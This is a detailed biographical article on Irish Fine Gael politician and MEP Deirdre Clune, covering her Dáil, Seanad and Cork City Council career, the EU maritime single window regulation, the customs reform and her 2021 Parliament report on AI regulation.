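# Deirdre Clune: Cork politician, Fine Gael TD and senator, and Member of the European Parliament

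## Who is Deirdre Clune, and what did she do in Irish politics?

Deirdre Clune (born 1959) is an Irish politician and civil engineer from Cork. She belongs to Fine Gael, a centre-right party, and represented Cork South-Central in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, from 1997 to 2002 and again from 2007 to 2011. She sat on Cork City Council from 1999 to 2007, served as Lord Mayor of Cork in 2005 and 2006, and was a senator from 2011 to 2014. She was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) for Ireland South from 2014 to 2019 and from February 2020 to 2024. In her second term she helped negotiate the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

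### Elections to the Dáil and the Seanad

A member of the Dáil is called a TD, short for Teachta Dála. Voters elect TDs by the single transferable vote, in constituencies with several seats each, and rank as many candidates as they like. Officials set a quota by dividing the number of valid votes by one more than the number of seats and taking the next whole number up. In a five-seat constituency, as Cork South-Central was in Clune's time, the quota is just over a sixth of the vote. Anyone who reaches it takes a seat, and their surplus votes pass to other candidates according to the next preferences on the ballots. When no surplus is left, the candidate in last place drops out and those ballots transfer in the same way. The last seat often goes to someone still short of the quota because everybody else has dropped out.

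The upper house, the Seanad, has 60 members. The Taoiseach (prime minister) appoints eleven, university graduates elect six, and the other 43 are elected from five panels, each meant for people with knowledge of a field such as agriculture, labour or culture. The public does not vote in the panel elections. The reference article *Cultural and Educational Panel* lists the electors as city and county councillors and members of the incoming Dáil and outgoing Seanad. The Seanad election follows the Dáil election, so a politician who has just lost a Dáil seat can ask party colleagues for their votes in the Seanad election.

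Clune stood in eight Irish elections between 1997 and 2011. The figures below come from *Deirdre Clune*, her entry on ElectionsIreland.org (Took and Donnelly, 2024). The fourth column gives her first-preference vote as a fraction of the quota.

| Election | First preferences | Share | Quotas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 Dáil, Cork South-Central | 4,602 | 8.36% | 0.50 | Won fifth seat, ninth count |
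| 1999 Cork City Council, South-East | 1,146 | 12.66% | 0.89 | Won second seat, fourth count |
| 2002 Dáil, Cork South-Central | 5,535 | 10.02% | 0.60 | Lost, sixth count |
| 2002 Seanad, Industrial and Commercial Panel | 35 | 3.66% | – | Lost |
| 2004 Cork City Council, South-East | 2,307 | 20.26% | 1.42 | Won first seat, first count |
| 2007 Dáil, Cork South-Central | 5,739 | 9.72% | 0.58 | Won third seat, sixth count |
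| 2011 Dáil, Cork South-Central | 5,650 | 8.82% | 0.53 | Lost, tenth count |
| 2011 Seanad, Cultural and Educational Panel | 103 | 9.67% | 0.58 | Won first seat, fourteenth count |

(Took and Donnelly print the last vote as 103,000, because Seanad officials give each ballot a value of 1,000 so that they can transfer fractions of it.)

Her share of the vote in Dáil elections stayed between 8 and 10 percent over fourteen years, always well under a quota. Her highest share came in 2002, when she lost. With a vote of that size, she depended on transfers and on how her party's other candidates did.

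### The engineer in the Dáil

Clune earned a degree in civil engineering from University College Cork in 1980, a diploma in management engineering from Trinity College Dublin in 1983, and a higher diploma in environmental engineering from Cork in 1996. Both she and Fine Gael's *Deirdre Clune, MEP* date the higher diploma to 1996, though the university once gave 1995. According to her short account for University College Cork, she worked as a consulting engineer for Delap and Waller in Dublin, Roughton and Partners in London, and Arup in Cork.

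She had joined Young Fine Gael, the party's youth wing, as a student. She told John Byrne, for the *Magill* magazine profile *The lady Lord Mayors*, that she worked her way up through her local branch after returning from England in 1986. For years, though, she was too busy with her children to run for office. Her chance came in 1997, when her father, Peter Barry, retired after 28 years as a TD. She stood in Cork South-Central and won the last of its five seats. She was the third generation of her family in the Dáil, after her father and her grandfather, Anthony Barry.

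In her first term she sat on the parliamentary committee for health and children. In June 2000 Fine Gael appointed her to its front bench as opposition spokesperson on arts, heritage, the Gaeltacht (the Irish-speaking districts) and the islands. In February 2001 she moved to environmental and consumer affairs, which better suited her engineering training. She was the only engineer in that Dáil, according to University College Cork's *Alumni Achievement Awards 2006* (2006), and in 2002 the engineers' professional institute made her an honorary fellow for this.

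Waste was the pressing environmental question while she held the second brief. In Dáil Éireann's *Waste Management (Amendment) (No. 2) Bill, 2001* (2001), the minister opening the debate said that Ireland buried about 90 percent of its municipal waste and that shops gave away about 1.2 billion plastic bags a year, roughly 325 per person. The bill allowed levies of up to 15 pence on each bag and up to £15 on each tonne of landfill, which would go into a new environment fund. Those parts drew less criticism than section 4, which transferred the power to make waste plans from elected councillors to council managers. The government argued that three of the fifteen authorities in three regional groups had refused to adopt their plans and were holding up the rest. The opposition called the change anti-democratic because managers do not answer to voters.

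Clune had an interest in that dispute both as a TD and as a city councillor, roles she held together until 2002. On the council she helped to draft a joint waste management strategy. She later praised the bag levy, telling Sheridan in *I think Europe has been good for Ireland*, a 2019 interview for the Cork newspaper *The Echo*, that "the tax on the plastic bag is a great success." In the same interview she opposed a ban on plastic because she thought it too useful in medicine to lose, but she wanted producers to take more responsibility for it and more of it to be recyclable. She also suggested a deposit scheme for bottles. She called climate change "a really critical issue" and wanted more electric cars and buses and less driving. She was gentler on farming, describing Irish food production as among the most carbon neutral anywhere, a generous assessment given that she conceded the sector's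 methane was a problem.

Her first spell in the Dáil ended in May 2002. Fine Gael had hoped to keep its two seats in Cork South-Central, but only Simon Coveney won one for the party. Clune lost although she had won 933 more first preferences than in 1997. The party was collapsing nationally, and had only 21 seats when the Irish Examiner's *Clune loses FG Cork seat, FF gain in Carlow-Kilkenny* reported her defeat. She ran for the Seanad that summer and got 35 votes. "There was a void there when the national politics was gone," she told Byrne.

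### Cork City Council and the year as Lord Mayor

The council seat she had won in 1999 was now her only office. In 2004 she doubled her vote and topped the poll in the South-East ward. She sat on the committees for planning, for roads and transportation, and for docklands redevelopment, and contributed to the Cork Area Strategic Plan.

Cork's councillors elect the Lord Mayor from among themselves for a one-year term. After the 2004 elections, Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael and Labour held 25 of the 31 seats and agreed to take turns holding the office, so Clune was almost certain to become Lord Mayor once Fine Gael's eight councillors chose her a year in advance. She promptly told Roche in *Incoming mayor backs direct vote* that voters should elect the Lord Mayor directly, on the same day as the council and for a term of perhaps five years. She thought one year was too short to change anything major,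 and she also wanted the office to have a budget and much wider powers.

Clune became the 68th Lord Mayor of Cork on 27 June 2005, in the vote that RTÉ's *New mayors for Cork, Dublin and Limerick* describes. Some accounts say her term began on 20 May, but that cannot be right, because Cork City Council's roll of honorary citizens, *Freedom of the City*, shows her predecessor, Seán Martin, still acting as Lord Mayor on 23 May, when he proposed the footballer Roy Keane and the runner Sonia O'Sullivan for the honour. Clune followed her father (1970–71) and grandfather (1960–61) in the post, and was only the third woman to hold it, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael woman elected mayor of Dublin*.

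The Socialist councillor Mick Barry, who voted against Clune, told Byrne that the parties to the pact wanted privatisation by the back door. He asked which women the new Lord Mayor represented, when working-class women had borrowed from credit unions to pay their refuse charges after the council threatened to stop collecting. He also objected to her pay, which he put at over €100,000 a year, counting both the mayor's and the councillor's allowances. A year later, The Irish Times' *€82,000 salary for mayor of Cork criticised* reported the same complaint from him about her successor, with a lower figure for the salary alone.

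The pay was easier to attack because the job had so little power. Michael Gallagher, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, told Byrne that lord mayors had no executive powers and mostly went to openings. Clune's year in office fits that description, though it was busy because Cork was European Capital of Culture in 2005. She received ambassadors, visited schools and companies, and sat on the governing body of University College Cork. When the university gave her an alumni award in 2006, it credited her with helping to make the culture year a success, though award citations are usually generous and she took office halfway through the year.

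In September 2005, Clune gave a speech to new engineering graduates, which University College Cork (2005) published. Ireland was then in a long boom, and she told them that the country had become "cash rich and time poor". She said that house prices had risen far faster than salaries, commutes were growing, and small children were spending longer in childcare than many people spent at work. She suggested that engineers could design solutions to some of these problems. She also praised the university's record in winning research grants, and the work of Science Foundation Ireland, the state's research funding agency, in bringing leading scientists to Irish universities.

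The other occasion was the award of the freedom of the city to Mary McAleese, the Belfast-born President of Ireland. Clune proposed it on 8 May 2006 and the council agreed unanimously. The Irish Times' *President McAleese awarded Freedom of Cork* reported that at the ceremony Clune praised the President's work for reconciliation between the communities in Ireland, much of it behind the scenes. The Irish Times' *North South links form a legacy* recounts that Belfast's Lord Mayor, Wallace Browne, had invited Clune to the launch of his city's cultural programme, in recognition of a Cork 2005 scheme that joined the two cities' councils and arts bodies. Some accounts end Clune's term on 23 May 2006, but she was still in office on 30 May, when McAleese thanked the Lord Mayor at City Hall (McAleese, 2006, *Remarks by President McAleese on the Occasion of the Conferring*). Labour's Michael Ahern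 succeeded Clune.

### Back to the Dáil, then the Seanad

In 2005, Byrne asked Clune whether the mayoralty was a stepping stone back to national politics. She said no, but added that she might well run if the party selected her. It did, and in May 2007 she won back a seat in Cork South-Central, this time the third of five. She left the council because Irish law no longer allowed anyone to be both a TD and a councillor.

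While still in opposition, Fine Gael made her deputy spokesperson on enterprise, with special responsibility for innovation, and in July 2010 promoted her to spokesperson on innovation and research. *The focus on science and technology is working*, a later statement that the party published under her name, welcomed a wider role for Science Foundation Ireland. As well as funding research, the agency would promote public understanding of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in the hope that more people would study them. The statement's main argument was that computing and the sciences would create jobs.

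Clune lost her seat again in February 2011, although Fine Gael, unlike in 2002, did well, having its best general election to that point and entering government. Her seat in Cork South-Central went to a party colleague, Jerry Buttimer. Under the single transferable vote, candidates compete with members of their own party as well as with opponents, and Clune received only 89 fewer first preferences than when she won in 2007.

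Two months later, on 26 April, she won the first of the five seats on the Seanad's Cultural and Educational Panel, and became Fine Gael's Seanad spokesperson on enterprise, jobs and innovation. She also raised issues outside that brief. In March 2014, in one of her last contributions, she argued that sex offenders who refused to join a treatment programme in prison should serve longer sentences, and asked whether anyone had studied how those who took part fared afterwards. The exchange appears in *Deirdre Clune, former Senator, former TD*, her page on the parliamentary monitoring site KildareStreet. According to the site's last yearly tally, she spoke in 37 debates and committee discussions, below the average for senators, though its editors warn that such numbers do not measure quality.

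She resigned from the Seanad on 27 May 2014, after winning a seat in the European Parliament. MEPs sit in cross-national political groups, and Fine Gael belongs to the largest, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group. Most of the detailed work happens in committees, each with its own policy field. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft Parliament's position and lead the negotiations. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate compromises with the rapporteur. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, also adopts a position, and the three institutions then settle the final text in talks called trilogues. Parliament can also adopt a non-binding own-initiative report, without a Commission proposal, to tell the Commission what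 MEPs would like to see in a future law.

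## What did she do in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024?

### The elections of 2014 and 2019

Irish voters elect MEPs by the same transferable vote as their TDs, but in much larger constituencies. In 2014 Clune ran in South, usually called Ireland South, which had four seats and covered ten counties across all of Munster and the southern part of Leinster. Fine Gael ran three candidates. Seán Kelly, a sitting MEP from Kerry, looked safe, so Clune's real rival was her other running mate, Simon Harris, a young TD from Wicklow who became Taoiseach ten years later. In *South Constituency*, a pre-election guide for The Irish Times, McGee called her one of the quieter politicians in the Irish parliament and could not link her to any big campaign. He thought she might lose votes because she lived so near Kelly, but he still rated her the party's best chance of a second seat.

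In the election on 23 May 2014, Clune got 47,453 first preferences (7.2 percent of the vote, or 0.36 of a quota), 4,030 fewer than Harris. She trailed him until the tenth count, when officials distributed the votes of Phil Prendergast, the outgoing Labour MEP. More than 6,500 of them went to Clune, over 2,000 more than Harris received. Her lead grew at the next count with transfers from Diarmuid O'Flynn, an independent who had campaigned against repaying bank bondholders. She took the last seat by about 3,500 votes, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland South*, and credited the transfers to having visited "every town and village". It probably also helped that she, Prendergast and O'Flynn were all from Munster, while Harris came from the far end of the constituency.

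Neither Clune nor Kelly reached the quota. Fine Gael won two of the four seats with just under 28 percent of first preferences, while Fianna Fáil won one with about 32 percent, because most of its votes went to one candidate, Brian Crowley. This was a good result for Fine Gael, whose national share fell by almost seven points to 22.3 percent, though it kept its four MEPs, according to Trinity College Dublin's account of the election.

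On 24 May 2019 Clune did better, with 64,605 first preferences, or 9.0 percent of the vote and 0.54 of a quota. Ireland South now had five seats, and she won the fifth, but she could not take it up immediately because the extra seat depended on the United Kingdom leaving the EU. In 2018 EU leaders had agreed to share 27 of the 73 British seats among fourteen countries once Britain left, including two for Ireland. When Ireland voted, however, Britain was still a member and was electing its own MEPs. The Department of Housing, Planning and Local Government's *European Parliament Election Results 2019* (2019) explains that, under Irish law, the last candidate elected in Dublin and the last in South had to wait until the British withdrawal took legal effect.

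The finishing order therefore mattered, and it changed late. After eighteen counts Clune was in line for the fourth seat, 2,441 votes ahead of Grace O'Sullivan of the Green Party. Officials then eliminated Liadh Ní Riada of Sinn Féin, who was 358 votes behind O'Sullivan. Ní Riada's transfers gave O'Sullivan 15,681 votes and Clune 9,038. O'Sullivan finished on 119,701 and Clune on 112,162, both short of the quota of 119,855. This left Clune with what RTÉ's *O'Sullivan, Clune take final two seats in Ireland South* called "the so-called Brexit seat".

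The new Parliament opened on 2 July 2019 without Clune. The Echo's *Marathon election count ends with Deirdre Clune on subs bench* reported that she would have to wait until at least 31 October, then the deadline for Britain to leave the EU. Britain left three months after that date, and her membership resumed on 1 February 2020. Barry Andrews of Fianna Fáil, who had won the last seat in Dublin, had the same wait.

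### Committees

In her first term Clune worked on transport and tourism and on employment and social affairs. When she came back, she moved to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which deals with product rules, consumer law and customs. Her work on artificial intelligence, including a 2021 report and the AI Act, came through this committee. Her profile on Parliament's website, *Deirdre Clune*, gives these places for the second term:

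| Committee | Role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) | Full member | February 2020 to July 2024 |
| Special committee on the COVID-19 pandemic | Full member | March 2022 to July 2023 |
| Transport and Tourism | Substitute | February to December 2020 |
| Special committee on beating cancer | Substitute | September 2020 to March 2022 |
| Environment, Public Health and Food Safety | Substitute | December 2020 to July 2024 |
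| Subcommittee on Human Rights | Substitute | December 2020 to July 2024 |
| Subcommittee on Public Health | Substitute | March 2023 to July 2024 |

A substitute can speak in committee and take on files, but votes only in place of an absent full member. Clune also belonged to the delegation for relations with Central America and to the joint assembly of European and Latin American parliamentarians.

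In her second term she worked more on health than might be expected of someone whose main committee was IMCO. She held meetings on the "right to be forgotten" for cancer survivors, under which people who have recovered would not have to disclose the illness to lenders and insurers for the rest of their lives. In April 2024, in one of her last votes, she supported giving makers of diagnostic tests more time to meet new EU rules, because she feared shortages. The same day she voted for a body to police ethics in the EU institutions, and she wanted it to have powers of investigation.

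### The European Maritime Single Window

Clune's main law from her first term concerned paperwork for ships. A ship calling at an EU port has to report its crew, passengers, cargo, dangerous goods, stores, waste for unloading and any illness on board, and supply information for security, border and customs checks. EU ports receive over two million calls a year. The Commission estimated that the industry's staff spent 4.6 million hours a year on the reports, or a little over two hours per call.

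A 2010 directive was meant to simplify this by having each country set up a single window, one electronic entry point for all the reports. But the directive let countries and ports interpret it differently, so a ship could face different questions, in a different format, at each stop. *Maritime Single Window*, an explainer from the Dutch shipowners' association KVNR, says this freedom left crews with more administration than before.

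The Commission proposed a replacement in May 2018, and the transport committee made Clune its rapporteur. She already knew the complaint: one of her first meetings as an MEP, she later told Parliament, had been with people from the shipping industry who described it to her. The committee adopted her report on 10 January 2019. According to the European Parliament's *European maritime single window environment*, its amendments would

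- stop countries from adding new reporting requirements without the Commission's approval, except in exceptional circumstances;
- let neighbouring countries share a window;
- give each window a clear legal basis, so that somebody was responsible for collecting and distributing the data;
- make communication run both ways, so that authorities could reply to the ship through the window;
- have the Commission build an optional access point for the whole EU, five years after the law took effect.

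Shipowners and ports disagreed about the access point. The two main shipowners' groups strongly supported it. In Maritime Professional's *EU Shipping Industry Urges to Adot Clune Report* (2019), Martin Dorsman of the European Community Shipowners' Associations compared it to a router. A shipping company would send its data to one EU address, which would forward the data to the right national window and return the reply. John Butler of the World Shipping Council added that a carrier working in several countries would then need only one IT connection. Dorsman also worried that if every country installed and updated its own copy of the interface, the copies could diverge again over time.

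The European Sea Ports Organisation (ESPO) liked most of the report, particularly its emphasis on common data and its respect for systems that already worked. It objected to the access point, which it thought would duplicate the national windows. Many large ports run a port community system, a local platform that handles official reports and much other business between ships, terminals and hauliers. ESPO's *Vote Clune report* (2019) argued that these ports would never give up their platforms for a central one that did less. The access point would then add a layer that nobody had yet budgeted for, and governments would have to pay to link their own systems to it.

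Both sides had a reasonable case, because they would face different costs. A carrier that calls at twenty ports saves money by maintaining only one connection. A port that has already built a good system gains little from a second route into it, and may have to help support both.

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed a text on 7 February, less than a month after the committee vote, according to Pape's *European maritime single window* (2019). Parliament approved it on 18 April and the Council on 13 June. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1239 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2025), keeps the national windows but requires them to collect the same information in the same way. It has four main parts.

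The first is a common data set, a list of every item that any port authority in the EU may ask for. A government that wants to add an item has to apply to the Commission, which decides within three months. In an emergency, a government can demand extra data for up to three months without approval, and the Commission can then allow two more periods of the same length.

Each country must also run a window with two standard ways to submit information. Large companies can connect their own computers to it through software the Commission supplies. Everyone else can use a website or upload a spreadsheet.

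Another rule is that a ship should report only once per port call. For example, if a ship sails from Cork to Rotterdam without stopping outside the EU, the relevant data it gave on departure must be available for its report on arrival. Customs information can be reused this way only if customs law allows it.

The regulation kept the access point in a reduced form, as a voluntary "common addressing service". The Commission has to develop it only once the standard interface is fully in place. The regulation defines it as a way to start a direct connection between a company's computers and the right national window, which sounds more like a directory than another place to file reports. Countries may keep other reporting channels, including port community systems, as long as nobody has to use them. ESPO therefore got most of what it wanted, although shipowners were promised something like their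 router.

Parliament debated the deal on the day of the vote, at the end of the parliamentary term, and the president of the sitting remarked on how empty the chamber was. The European Parliament's *Ευρωπαϊκό περιβάλλον ναυτιλιακής ενιαίας θυρίδας (συζήτηση)* (2019) records the debate, with each speech in its original language despite the Greek title. Clune called the law "a win—win for everybody" and expected it to halve reporting time. The transport commissioner, Violeta Bulc, said it would cut reporting time by 60 percent, or about 2.5 million hours a year, and save up to €725 million by 2030. But 2.5 million hours is about 54 percent of the Commission's own estimate of 4.6 million, a proportion closer to Clune's figure than to Bulc's.

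Some of the doubts raised in that debate seem better founded now than they did then. Wim van de Camp, a Dutch member of Clune's own group, said that the 2010 directive had rather failed. He worried about how the different port systems would work together in practice, and asked Bulc to watch the implementation closely. Gesine Meissner, a German liberal and a shadow rapporteur on the file, welcomed the arrival, "on paper at least", of digital port paperwork.

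The regulation began to apply on 15 August 2025, six years after it took effect. The European Commission's *European Maritime Single Window environment (EMSWe) implementation monitoring survey analysis report* (2025) is based on answers given that autumn by the 22 EU countries with seaports, plus Norway and Iceland. None expected to have a compliant window in 2025. Eight planned to have one in 2026 and fourteen by the end of 2027, while Germany and Greece expected to take longer. In early 2024, fourteen countries had still expected to be ready in 2025. Ireland aimed to have both the computer connection and the website ready in the second quarter of 2027, and asked the Commission to clarify what technical help it would give.

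Governments gave common reasons for late IT projects, such as slow procurement, lack of money and, in Romania, users who preferred the old system. But the Commission also caused some of the delay. It was due to adopt the common data set by August 2021 but did not do so until November 2022, and its rules for the computer interface, due at the same time, date from 2023. France and Slovenia said in the Commission's survey that late or changing EU specifications had held them up. The EU's own part of the work has since progressed. EMSA's *2025*, the European Maritime Safety Agency's account of that year, reports that the agency had delivered all the common databases, though no country had connected its working system to them at the time of the survey.

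Shipping companies will miss most of the benefits of the common rules until the windows work, and the savings promised for 2030 will probably come late or fall short. The Commission has to review the law by 15 August 2027. If countries keep to the dates they gave in 2025, Germany, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Lithuania will still lack a compliant interface at the time of the review, so the Commission will be able to say little about some of Europe's largest ports.

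### Due diligence and customs

In her second term Clune drafted IMCO's opinion of 3 March 2023 on the corporate sustainability due diligence directive. The proposed directive would make large companies look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and those of their suppliers. The legal affairs committee led Parliament's work on it. Other committees use opinions to advise the lead committee on the parts of a law that touch their own field, but the lead committee can ignore them, so Clune had much less influence here than over the shipping law.

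Clune had a bigger job as Parliament's rapporteur for a complete overhaul of the EU Customs Code, which the Commission had proposed in May 2023. The growth of online shopping was a major reason for the reform. About 65 percent of parcels entering the EU carried a deliberately low declared value, which cost governments revenue, and many of the goods did not meet EU safety standards. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament adopts its position on major reform of EU Customs Code*, online platforms would have one day after a sale to send customs authorities details of goods coming from outside the EU. Companies that passed strict checks in advance would face fewer later, so officials could concentrate on riskier shipments.

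The plan also included a data hub, a single IT system for all the EU's customs authorities. Clune backed this central system from the start, whereas in the shipping law Parliament and the Council had kept about two dozen national systems and tried to make them alike. She called the hub "a vital step forward" but said it had to come quickly. Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 by 486 votes to 19, with 97 abstentions. Agence Europe reported opposition from two groups to the right of the EPP, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Identity and Democracy. With elections due in June, the negotiations with governments passed to the next Parliament and another rapporteur.

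### Departure and the 2024 election

By then Clune had decided to leave. On 15 November 2023 she announced that she would not seek a nomination for the 2024 election, having told the Taoiseach, Leo Varadkar, earlier that month. She gave no specific reason in her statement, which Cox quotes at length in *Fine Gael MEP Deirdre Clune will not contest next election*. She said that the decision had not been easy, thanked her husband and four sons, and said that politics "requires much sacrifice, not least from close family members". Frances Fitzgerald, a Fine Gael MEP for Dublin, had made a similar announcement the week before. Varadkar praised Clune's work on consumer protection and the rights of cancer survivors, and noted how few politicians had won election at almost every level open to them. She remained an MEP until 15 July 2024.

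Ireland South again had five seats in June 2024. The Cork City Returning Officer's *Result Sheet South* (2024) lists the winners, in order, as Seán Kelly of Fine Gael, Billy Kelleher of Fianna Fáil, the independent Michael McNamara, Cynthia Ní Mhurchú of Fianna Fáil and Kathleen Funchion of Sinn Féin. Only Kelly and Kelleher had also won in 2019. O'Sullivan, who had beaten Clune to the fourth seat that year, lost her seat.

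Fine Gael fell from two seats to one. Its second candidate, John Mullins, got 33,281 first preferences, about half of what Clune had received five years earlier. He stayed in until the eighteenth of twenty counts, when he was more than 20,000 votes behind the next candidate. Clune's absence may well have hurt the party, since she, unlike Mullins, had been a sitting MEP. But the party's total vote in the constituency also dropped, from 31 percent to 23 percent, and Kelly took nearly four-fifths of it. In 2014 Fine Gael had won two seats with almost the same vote, measured in quotas, because its three candidates had shared it more evenly. This time Fianna Fáil's vote was more evenly split, and it won two seats with nearly 10,000 fewer first preferences than Fine Gael.

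## What did her 2021 report on artificial intelligence ask for?

Clune's 2021 report was Parliament's response to the digital strategy that the Commission had published in February 2020, along with a white paper on AI. As IMCO's rapporteur, she had to cover both the remaining barriers within Europe's online market and the use of AI in products and services for consumers. On AI, the non-binding report mainly called for a new EU law with stricter duties for riskier uses. The committee adopted the report on 14 April 2021 with 39 votes in favour and 5 abstentions, according to European Interest's *MEPs call for common set of rules on AI and more support*. The full Parliament passed it as a resolution on 20 May by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Shaping the digital future of Europe*.

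Clune called AI "positive and transformative" in the EPP Group's *Make Europe frontrunner in Artificial Intelligence rules* (2021), a press release from the morning of the committee vote. She said AI could help to treat diseases and reduce the environmental impact of farming, but people would have to trust it first. She also said businesses and start-ups needed "room for innovation".

### From draft to resolution

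Clune's draft had about 33 paragraphs. Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's work, lists 201 amendments to it from IMCO members, all dated 26 January 2021. Twenty of them appear in Parltrack's *Activities of Deirdre CLUNE related to 2020/2216(INI)*, because a rapporteur can amend her own draft. The committee discussed the amendments on 22 February, and nine other committees sent opinions. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021), has 93 paragraphs, and its topics include smart farming, museums' archives and tourism.

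Comparing the draft, the amendments and the final wording shows fairly well who contributed what, though not perfectly, since the final wording was a compromise and several groups sometimes wanted the same thing.

### A law based on risk

In paragraph 41, Parliament asked the Commission for a common EU framework for AI that was "human-centric, risk-based, clear and future-proof". A risk-based law would place more duties on a company whose software sorts job applications than on one whose software recommends films. Clune's draft already included "risk-based", and she added "future-proof" by amendment. "Human-centric", EU shorthand for technology that serves people and respects their rights, came from another member.

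Clune wanted the law to define AI broadly so that it would not go out of date as techniques changed. Her draft definition would have covered all automated decision-making, complex algorithmic systems and machine learning. Claudia Gamon, an Austrian liberal, thought no concrete definition was necessary. In an amendment listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Claudia GAMON related to 2020/2216(INI)*, she pointed out that cybersecurity and the internet had no common definition either. Paragraph 46 keeps Clune's broad definition but omits her list of techniques. The omission made the definition easier to agree on, but a company could not have used it to tell whether the law would apply to its software.

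Paragraph 55 deals with how to measure risk. The Commission's white paper had suggested treating an AI system as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. Hospital software that diagnoses patients would probably qualify, but the hospital's appointment system would not. Most of the new duties would apply only to high-risk systems. Clune's draft asked the Commission to avoid a "restrictive, binary approach" and to look at the context and specific use of each system. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Pirate Party and the Greens' shadow rapporteur, agreed. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2216(INI)*, he wanted a framework "more detailed than high and low risk". He also proposed the "most stringent" requirements for the riskiest systems, and the final text uses those words.

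Clune's draft of this paragraph did not mention bans. Members of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, wanted the law to allow "the banning of highly dangerous technologies", and another amendment would have banned lethal autonomous weapons. Parliament settled on "the possibility to prohibit harmful or discriminatory practices", without naming any.

### Protection for consumers

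The strongest consumer protections came mostly from other members. Paragraph 42, on human control, began as an amendment by Kolaja, who wanted humans always to control algorithms and people to have effective means of redress. He also wanted algorithms to be open to audit and facial recognition to be banned. Parliament kept the redress, asked for "an adequate degree" of human control instead of constant control, and left out the audits and the ban.

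In paragraph 50, Parliament asked for a legal duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. This was in neither the draft nor Clune's amendments, but she argued for it publicly. In *European Parliament in favour of resolution to improve use of AI*, a report for Agence Europe, Mangin quotes her as saying, "Consumers need to know when they are interacting with AI."

Paragraph 65 concerns compensation. Under the EU's 1985 product liability rules, someone injured by a faulty product had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This is hard even with a simple product such as a kettle. It is harder with a robot lawnmower that learns from its surroundings, because the owner may have no way of finding out why it turned left. If the law reversed the burden of proof, the maker would have to show that its product was not to blame.

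In her draft, Clune asked only for an update of the liability rules, and she added product safety in her own amendment. Reversing the burden of proof was an S&D proposal, which Parltrack's *70 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2020/2216(INI)* gives in full. Maldonado López, a Spanish member, also wanted new definitions of "product", "damage" and "defect", and compensation for non-material harm. The same amendment appears under a Portuguese colleague's name in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/2216(INI)*. Parliament accepted the new definitions but did not take up compensation for non-material harm. It asked the Commission only to consider reversing the burden of proof, "in clearly defined cases and after a proper assessment".

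### Room for small firms

Clune's priorities are clearest in the parts about business. Her proposal that the Commission check the effect on small firms before proposing any law went into paragraph 2 almost unchanged. She had less success with "one in, one out", the principle that the Commission should remove an old burden for each new one it creates. Kolaja wanted to delete the paragraph containing it, and the final version only asks the Commission to follow "its guiding principles".

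In paragraph 17, which came from another member, Parliament warned that needlessly complex rules could make small firms less competitive, and said that AI laws should not create "unjustified administrative burdens". Under paragraph 58, which was Clune's, new requirements should be understandable and practicable, and should fit into each sector's existing rules where possible. A maker of medical devices, for example, could then deal with AI in the safety checks it already has to pass.

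She also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before selling them widely. Her draft would have opened these to start-ups "regardless of the risk profile of their product", and said that sandboxes could encourage innovation without any harm to consumer protection. The S&D members wanted authorities to apply the precautionary principle, which favours caution when the possible harm is serious and the evidence uncertain, and Kolaja wanted a controlled environment. Paragraph 59 includes both conditions and drops the phrase about risk profiles. But it keeps Clune's call for governments to "make use of" sandboxes, which the S&D members had wanted to weaken to "consider" and Kolaja to "evaluate".

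Clune had thought a voluntary label for trustworthy AI could improve consumer trust, but Parliament was less enthusiastic. In paragraph 57, MEPs said they might consider a label once there were clear laws and enforcement, and warned that it would be hard to design because buyers know much less about an algorithm than its maker does.

### How one paragraph changed

The bargaining is clearest in paragraph 44, which was paragraph 20 in the draft. In the original version, Clune noted that EU law already covered AI to varying degrees, asked the Commission to explain how existing and new rules would work together, and ended by calling it "important not to over-regulate AI".

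Members proposed several changes:

- Kolaja deleted the ending.
- Maldonado López replaced it with a line about cooperation between EU countries.
- In a separate amendment, she and Leitão-Marques added that AI raised new and unresolved legal questions for consumers.
- Clune softened the ending herself. She suggested concentrating on "filling the existing legal gaps in order to avoid over-regulating AI".

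The adopted paragraph opens with the S&D point about unresolved questions. The request for guidance that follows uses Clune's phrase, "fill the existing legal gaps", but omits her reason for it. The paragraph closes with Maldonado López's line about cooperation. A request for "a proportionate and consistent legal framework" replaces the warning against over-regulation.

Parliament settled two other disagreements with the same word, "proportionate". In paragraph 58, Clune had wanted to keep administrative burdens "to a minimum", and Parliament wanted them "proportionate". In paragraph 41, she had wanted the new framework to create no duplication or new barriers, and Parliament asked for it to be "proportionate according to the level of risk". Hardly anyone opposes proportionate rules, which helps to explain the large majorities, but MEPs who voted in favour could still disagree about how strict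 the rules should be. Mangin reported that Parliament had called for AI not to fall victim to over-regulation. The closest passage in the final text is paragraph 88, which says that "unclear, excessive or fragmented regulation" can drive start-ups out of Europe.

The report's tone on AI itself changed in a similar way. Clune's draft called AI "a force for good for all European citizens", but Parliament, following Kolaja, said that it had "the potential to improve certain areas" only if developers obeyed the law.

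### Comparison with the Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a week after the committee vote. Its first version, which governments and MEPs later changed a good deal, matched many of the requests:

| Parliament's request | The Commission's proposal of April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Risk-based framework (41) | A single regulation with bans, strict duties for high-risk systems, disclosure duties for some others and few obligations for the rest |
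| Human control and redress (42) | Human oversight of high-risk systems, but no new right for people harmed by AI to complain or seek a remedy |
| Broad definition (46) | Software made with any of a list of techniques, from machine learning to statistics, which the Commission could update |
| Telling consumers (50) | A duty to let people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, with an exception for law enforcement |
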